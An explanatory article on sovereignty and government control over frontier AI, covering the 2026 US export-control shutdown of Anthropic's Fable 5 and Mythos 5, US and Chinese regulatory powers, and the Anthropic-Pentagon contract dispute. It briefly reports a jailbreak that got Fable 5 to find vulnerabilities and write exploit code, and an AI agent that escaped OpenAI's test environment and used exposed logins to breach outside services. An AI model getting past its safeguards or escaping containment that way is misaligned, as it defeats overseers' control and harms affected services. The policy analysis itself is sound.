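# National sovereignty and the limits of government control over AI and weapons

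## What is the argument that nations do not control their own AI and weapons?

International law gives each state the right to govern its own territory. A government may decide what companies build there, which weapons its armed forces carry and which goods leave the country. That right extends to artificial intelligence (AI), which a few private companies are developing quickly and which armed forces have begun to use. Many commentators doubt that the right gives governments much control in practice. They argue that company executives make the important decisions, ministers depend on officers and software to carry out their orders, and foreign rivals build what they like, so a government mostly reacts to what others do.

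Doubt about whether nations control their own AI and weapons affects proposals for a global scheme, meaning any arrangement among states to limit, inspect or jointly run the development of advanced AI. Some people conclude that such a scheme must fail because governments could not keep their promises. Others conclude that governments would give up little by joining and might gain some control they now lack.

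In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, the American writer and former White House adviser Ben Rhodes (2026) described how AI companies and government officials pass responsibility to others. AI company heads say only the government can slow them down, while officials say the market will set the pace. Both add that they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China. Rhodes thinks this powerlessness is an illusion.

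### Authority and effective control

Authority here means the recognised legal right to decide a matter. Effective control is the ability to carry out the decision, and it comes in degrees. *Pervasive Not Perverse*, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1997), illustrates the difference with Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the production, sale and import of alcoholic drink, which gave the government clear authority. Officials tried for more than a decade to enforce the ban but could not, and the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it.

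Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority within its territory and to freedom from outside rule. People also use the word in other senses, some about what a state has a right to do and some about what it is able to do. Krasner (2001) separated four senses in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, and Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) applied them to AI in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. The examples below come from their work.

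| Sense of sovereignty | What it refers to | Authority or control? | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | How a state organises public authority inside its borders, and how well officials regulate behaviour there | Both | Indigenous nations in Canada assert ownership and control of their own data against the federal government's claims |
| Interdependence | A state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders | Control | South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad |
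| International legal | Recognition by other states, which brings the capacity to make treaties | Authority | Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI playbook for small states and took it to the United Nations in 2024 |
| Westphalian | The exclusion of outside powers from authority within the territory | Authority | South Koreans began building their own language models after OpenAI's GPT-4 described ownership of Dokdo, which their government regards as Korean, as disputed |

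Domestic sovereignty covers a government's control over AI companies and its own armed forces, while interdependence sovereignty covers its control over the movement of chips, data and model files across its borders.

Krasner called the four kinds of sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet no outside power was trying to run its institutions. The eastern European states of the Cold War had recognition and treaties while the Soviet Union penetrated their domestic institutions. The most relevant case for a global scheme is the European Union, whose members used their capacity to make treaties (international legal sovereignty) to set up a court and a monetary authority above themselves, and so chose to give up some Westphalian sovereignty.

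### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that these models come from a small number of firms in the United States and China, and that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running them. The American firms include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese firms include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

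These firms depend on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. People in the field call both the chips and the calculations "compute". Few companies supply the chips or the equipment to make them. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, the American firm Nvidia dominates the GPU market, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea dominate chip manufacture, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for etching circuits onto silicon, which cost roughly $380 million each. A government with one of these companies on its soil has leverage that most governments lack.

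An AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. To train a model, developers run it on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, the first stage of training uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and running that file to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

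Much of the dispute comes from the difference in scale between training a model and running it. Peter Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running the finished model can take only a few. Serving millions of customers still requires data centres, and newer "reasoning" systems use more compute for each answer, but a single copy needs little. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

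A copy of a finished model can be harder for a government to find than a training run, because training requires a very large site full of traceable chips, while the copy may be in a small room. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models without the developer's consent. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even if an unreleased model were deleted, other states could not confirm that every copy was gone.

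### The premises

The argument that nations do not control their own AI and weapons has five parts:

1. Governments have weak control over the companies that build AI.
2. They have weak control over how their own armed forces use weapons.
3. They cannot settle what rival states build.
4. Those rivals largely force their choices.
5. What control governments do have is shrinking.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, gives a careful version of premise 1 in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). He argues that people inside private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, but that states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and the firms themselves. The premise therefore concerns who decides first and who can overrule whom. Evidence for it includes cases where a company evades or outlasts a government's order, or where officials learn of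 a dangerous system only after its release. The premise is weakened when a company obeys even though doing so seriously harms it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut off its two most advanced models worldwide after a US export control order required it to obtain licences before supplying them to foreigners.

Government inaction is harder to interpret. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, James Görgen (2026) took the last two weeks of September 2026 as proof that AI had escaped government control. At the end of that period, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. The US government may have been unable to impose stricter terms, or it may not have wanted to, and only inability would support premise 1.

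Weapons differ from AI in that the armed forces are part of the state and have a duty to obey it. Premise 2 therefore depends on showing that what forces do can differ from what leaders order. Commanders interpret orders, and software now influences what commanders believe. Rhodes recounts that an AI chatbot led US analysts to think a Chinese vessel was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and that military planners drew up plans to seize the ship before anyone spotted the error. Suppliers may also try to limit how the military uses their products. Chesterman cites the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, whose chief executive asked that the military not use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Strong evidence for premise 2 would be cases in which forces used weapons, or held them ready, against their leaders' orders or without their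 knowledge. Cases in which leaders halted or redirected an operation and the forces complied would count against it, especially in a crisis, when the chain of command is under the most strain.

The lack of control in premise 3 comes from Westphalian sovereignty, under which no state has authority over what another builds on its own territory, and not from a failure of government. A state can still influence a rival through threats, bargains or the withholding of chips. The premise holds if a rival reaches the same capability at about the same time whatever anyone does. A measurable delay, or a programme that a rival cut back under pressure or by treaty, would weaken it.

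Premise 4 concerns pressure from abroad. Barnett notes that even a government confident of its control over domestic AI faces foreign economic and military incentives, and risks falling behind if it slows down alone. A government that wanted restraint but abandoned it when a rival moved would be a good example. Governments that kept holding back alone would be counterexamples, as would governments that raced against a rival who was not racing. Public statements are poor evidence because officials can cite a foreign threat to justify a policy they favour anyway. Internal records, compared with what the rival was actually doing at the time, are better evidence.

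Premise 5 is about change over time, and trends in the technology give some reason to accept it. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers can increasingly spread training across separate sites, which reduces their need for one large facility. Evidence that small operators can train or run consequential models without officials' knowledge would strengthen the premise. It would be weaker if governments became able to detect and stop more, for instance by tracking chips better while a handful of factories still make nearly all of them.

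Any such test also needs a fair baseline. Krasner observes in *Abiding Sovereignty* that states could never take control for granted, even in the centuries when everyone understood the rules of sovereignty. Comparing today's governments with an imagined past of full control would make premise 5 true by construction.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

The futility conclusion is that a global scheme must fail because states lack effective control. Governments keep treaty promises through national implementation, meaning the domestic laws and enforcement that make their own people and companies obey. If governments cannot direct their companies (premise 1) or their forces (premise 2), they cannot implement what they sign. They would also need verification, a way to check that other states comply, which gets harder each year if control is shrinking (premise 5). Every member is also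 tempted to cheat before its rivals do (premise 4). States that keep their promises then fall behind those that cheat, and the scheme collapses.

The pooling conclusion is that states lose little effective control by joining a scheme and can gain some. A government outside any scheme does not decide how fast its rival moves (premise 3), and it barely decides how fast it moves itself, because it must keep up (premise 4). The freedom it would give up by joining is therefore mostly nominal, and in exchange it would get a say over the rival's programme, which it could not have obtained alone. Krasner calls this kind of bargain "contracting", in which rulers accept limits on their own state on condition that the other signatories keep their side. Barnett reaches a similar view on technical grounds, arguing that sustained restraint of almost any kind implies international verification and mutual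 assurance. In 1945, the writer Emery Reves applied the same idea to war between sovereign nations.

Someone can accept all five premises and still be undecided between the two conclusions, because the premises leave open how weak government control is. Suppose two rival governments can each stop large training runs at home but not in the other's country. Each continues because the other does, but they could agree to stop together, which would give them control over an outcome that neither controlled alone. If neither could stop its own companies, neither would have a halt to offer. The case for pooling therefore holds only if premises 1 and 2 are true in a mild form, while the futility conclusion needs them to be true in a severe form. Premise 5 can also be used to support either conclusion. Those who think control is futile take it to show that any scheme will decay, while advocates of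 pooling take it as a reason for governments to act while training still needs sites they can find.

### From incomplete control to no control

The main logical risk in this argument is treating incomplete government control as no control at all. The World Economic Forum article, for example, describes control over AI development as "always an illusion", but it also says that countries are not powerless and that the Netherlands has something close to a veto over the world's chip supply through ASML. The article's evidence supports only the weaker claim that no country controls every stage.

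*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats a country's sovereignty over AI as a continuum, so incomplete control does not imply no control. It scores sovereignty as a weighted sum of four capacities (data, compute, models, and fit with local norms), each rated from 0 to 1 and weighted by the country's priorities. For data, compute and norms, spending an amount x yields a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how efficiently the country turns money into capacity. With a set at 1, one unit of spending gives 0.63, two give 0.86 and three give 0.95. The first unit adds the most, and no finite amount of spending brings the capacity to 1. The curve is assumed rather than measured, and the capacity that money buys is only part of effective control. But it captures the ordinary case, in which a government has some control but not full control.

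The pessimists' step can be defensible, though, because how much control is enough depends on the job. A tax office that misses some evasion still funds the state. Barnett sets a much stricter standard for the most dangerous AI, under which a regime may have failed if it lets through even one catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. A gap in control that would hardly matter to a scheme for slowing development could defeat one that must prevent every release. Anyone who calls a scheme futile therefore has to show that governments have less control than it requires, and anyone who favours pooling has to show that they have enough.

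## Can a government control the companies that build advanced AI on its soil?

A government can try to control an AI company by stopping a product, finding out what happens inside the laboratory, or steering the research, and it may be good at only one of these. In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models off the market within hours. But it still depends mostly on the companies to learn what they are building, and it has little say in what they build next. China's government has broader legal powers and has used them more harshly, but it too has had trouble steering research.

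### How the US government shut down two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

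Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what came next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and says the government gave the company only verbal evidence.

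At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

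Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

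The episode is strong evidence against the severe form of premise 1, in which governments cannot direct their AI companies at all. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, and by its own count the product had hundreds of millions of users, yet it complied the same evening. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had earlier turned down an informal request and complied only when legally ordered to.

The order was also crude. Commerce wrote it to keep foreigners from using the model, but it cut off every American user as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted this result and used export law because it was the tool they had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard US process for evaluating a model's security risks and of a proportionate remedy when the government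 finds a problem.

Stopping a product also does not always make its capabilities unavailable. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If it is correct, the shutdown denied attackers very little, because they could have used other models. The order also worked only because the models ran on servers from which Anthropic could withdraw them. A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

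### The doubtful legal basis

Export control law requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the Commerce letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. Officials had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. The rule Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce applied it to all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant.

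A larger difficulty is that using Fable 5 may not involve an export. A user types a prompt and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer who hands a secret chip design to a visiting French colleague has exported it to France. The rule covers Fable 5 only if answering a prompt counts as releasing the model.

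Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to doubt that it does:

- In a 2016 rule, Commerce's own export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- The bureau has treated cloud computing, in which customers use software on someone else's machines, as a service outside the export rules. A Fable 5 user likewise never sees the weights, the design or the source code.
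- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

The exclusion of object code helps counter Commerce's most likely reply, that remote access might hand over the technology bit by bit through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. If the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

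Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's position is more plausible, though unsettled. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some items for conducting cyberattacks are on the list. A model's answer about how to carry out such an attack might therefore itself be an export. But Commerce named the two models rather than a category of answer, so it would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to make a narrower order safe. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. House members evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover such use.

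Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export rules. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A company resisting such an order needs a judge to act within days, and until then the order stays in force even if the government's legal argument is weak.

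In this case the government had effective control but its authority was in doubt, roughly the reverse of the situation that pessimists about sovereignty usually describe.

### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had appeared to rule out this kind of intervention. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and code-breaking, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before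 releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they would choose together. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, whereas press reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't define "trusted partners" or set a date by which the public must get the model, so a company and the government could in principle restrict it to partners they choose indefinitely.

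The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain its contents, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

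The government next asked OpenAI to limit a release. The company had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but it began instead with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

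Critics on the left and right call the result licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is voluntary in name only when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but thinks the administration built the worst version of it, because the administration acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

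Their description is largely fair. OpenAI wanted to launch but waited until officials agreed before launching widely, as a company would under a licensing law. But such a law would also give the company a published standard and a way to appeal, and OpenAI had neither. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused, though the Anthropic case gave it reason to be careful.

The government has also applied its power unevenly. Rozenshtein noted in June that it reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting at the time, and a judge called the record the government later produced for it "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Officials may have been retaliating against Anthropic as well as containing a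 risk. The shutdown is still evidence of what the government can do to an AI company, but it is poor evidence that the government would do the same to every company that posed the same danger.

### What American law allows

A lasting system of control would need a firmer basis than emergency letters. The president can direct federal agencies, but he cannot create a mandatory permit system for a private industry without a statute, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block any attempt. The Supreme Court enforced limits of this kind on 20 February 2026, when it struck down the sweeping tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) argues that the ruling may affect executive power well beyond trade. The major questions doctrine holds that Congress must speak clearly before the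 executive can claim powers of great economic or political importance. The justices were divided, and the doctrine's future remains unsettled.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits even Congress. A law that makes people get official permission before they publish is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Academic AI research would probably receive full protection, while commercial research might receive less. To keep dangerous findings secret, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was immediate and specific, which is hard when experts still dispute the risk.

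Judges have not settled whether a model's weights are speech. A machine runs them, but a developer who posts them online is also publishing something. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The government's legal position is therefore weakest for open-weight models, which would also be the hardest to withdraw.

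The government created some of the legal gaps itself. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the export control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Thirteen months later, Commerce wanted to control two models but had no category for them, so it used a rule about military intelligence.

### The bills in Congress

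Congress could supply the missing authority, and support for this grew after June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would last, because a new administration can undo executive measures as easily as the old one made them. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic also supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that it was used through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

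By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI, none of them yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
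| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

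Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The Center for American Progress names the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to deal with the problem. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would help with the export question but would not give the government general power over models.

The sponsors agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous product, and it has already done so without a new law. They disagree much more about inspecting laboratories and slowing research, where the government now has the least power.

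### China's powers over its technology companies

China's government can hold back an AI product under rules written for AI. Since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the internet regulator. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes government vetting of models, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output.

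Chinese officials had already shown that they would use their powers against the country's largest technology firms. In November 2020 they halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group, worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the month before. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan and left the New York Stock Exchange.

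These cases leave little doubt that Beijing can stop a company. Yet Didi went ahead with its New York listing after regulators had reportedly suggested a delay. Like Anthropic in Sacks's account, Didi discounted an informal request and gave way only to formal orders, even though it operated in a one-party state. The campaign also frightened investors, and officials eased it as the economy weakened. Even with few legal limits, the government still had to weigh the economic effects of its orders.

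On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It therefore does not restrict the kind of access that the US Commerce Department cut off in June. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

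The American framework also appears to leave out open models, including the capable Chinese ones that many US start-ups use (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Beijing could forbid a laboratory to publish its next model, but it has so far let Chinese firms publish their weights, which helps them gain foreign users.

### Seeing inside the laboratory

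A government has to know about a danger before it can order a company to stop. In the June case, the finding that alarmed officials came from another company, Amazon, even though Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

American officials get access to new models mainly because companies agree to give it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or require the results to be public. The paper points to similar gaps in Executive Order 14409. A major developer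 could decline to take part, the NSA could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find a problem.

After the shutdown, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a large share of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued older work, so the shutdown was not the only cause, but a government's power to shut down a product gives it strong leverage when it asks to examine later models.

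Officials who have access to a nearly finished model still learn little about the laboratory that built it. A developer may run a powerful system internally for months before offering it to anyone. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models went unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. The congressman was arguing for a new shutdown power, and the account relies on what the companies disclosed. Even so, the harm came from a system still under test, so a check just before release could come too late to prevent such harm. Executive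 Order 14409 gives officials no right to enter a laboratory, inspect a training run or demand internal test results.

Chinese officials have more ways to find out what companies are doing. Besides the security assessments, the state has bought small stakes in some technology firms. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. A director can ask questions that an American regulator cannot. But a board seat mostly gives the state information about the business, and officials would still need engineers to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous.

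Premise 1 is mostly true of the United States with respect to this power. The government can see a good deal when a company cooperates, but it has little legal means of looking without that cooperation.

### Steering research

A government that wanted to steer research would have to influence which systems a company tries to build, how quickly, and what values it trains into them. The US government does this mainly as a customer. In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, steerable and controllable. A company that wants their business has a reason to comply, but it can still build different systems for other customers.

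The June order did affect work inside the laboratory in one respect, because it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. Officials could slow a laboratory's research this way, but they could not direct it toward better work. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worries the government. Over time it would also make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

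Setting a model's values by law would raise constitutional problems. Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave and train it to follow them. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) considers changing these documents the most effective way to change a model's behaviour, but warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. The government had more success with safeguards. Under pressure in June, Anthropic retrained a classifier to block what officials were worried about, though it did not change its plans for the next model.

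China's government has steered its AI companies more openly, with uneven results. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei instead of Nvidia's. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that training runs on the Huawei chips had kept failing and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model.

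### Do companies hold governments back?

The evidence so far does not establish why the US government has so little power over laboratories and research. One explanation is that the companies are too strong. They lobby hard, and they understand the technology better than the officials who would regulate it.

There is some evidence that companies have lobbied successfully. Officials first planned a 90-day access period for Executive Order 14409. According to press reports cited by Just Security, cutting it to 30 days was critical to winning over a sceptical industry. Trump also told agencies to design the framework with AI developers and named no other outside group. In late July companies campaigned against restrictions on open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by 77 companies and organisations, argued that open models let many more people find and fix flaws.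 Days later the administration finished a framework that apparently leaves those models out. The timing suggests the campaign may have had an effect, but officials also had legal reasons to avoid open weights, and many already agreed with the industry.

Some of the companies want stronger government oversight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the shutdown. OpenAI has also said it will press for mandatory evaluations. The companies may be doing this because they take the risks seriously. Just Security offers a more cynical explanation, that large firms benefit from rules that they help write and that smaller competitors struggle to meet. In either case, industry opposition cannot fully explain why the government lacks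 this oversight.

A stronger argument is that the companies know more about their models than the government does. When officials and Anthropic disagreed in June about whether the jailbreak was dangerous, it was Anthropic that could quickly run the same tasks on a range of models. The government can also test models. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for the new classified tests.

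The main counterargument is that the government has chosen not to act. In the opening section of Executive Order 14409, Trump praised his administration for removing constraints on AI developers and refused to burden them with heavy regulation. He had already revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office and later dropped the export rule on model weights. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes what followed as a series of case-by-case interventions by a White House that says AI should not be regulated. Giving up powers by choice does not show that a government was unable to use them. When the Trump administration decided that Fable 5 was a threat, it ended everyone's access to the model three days after its release.

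The order also suggests that the choice could change quickly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that Trump ruled out licensing in the same section where he ordered a test for dangerous models, the first thing a licensing agency would need. Congress could make the voluntary system mandatory with a single law, but hiring enough people who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one would take longer.

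## Who decides how armed forces use AI bought from private companies?

Armed forces buy much of their AI from commercial companies, which can attach conditions to the sale. If a company can enforce its conditions, it has some influence over how the state fights, which would support premise 2, that governments have weak control over how their own forces use weapons. In 2026 Anthropic disputed such conditions with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government stopped doing business with it. Anthropic could decide what to sell and on what terms, but it had no technical means of enforcing the two limits once the military had the model.

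### How the agreement broke down

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include "any lawful use"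 language in all its contracts for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections in emails that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed. He said that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who had the right to rule out these uses, and less about whether the military would pursue them.

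When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. The first threat implied that Claude was too risky to keep using, even though the second implied that the government needed it. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide whether the government can use it to force a company to supply AI on terms the company rejects.

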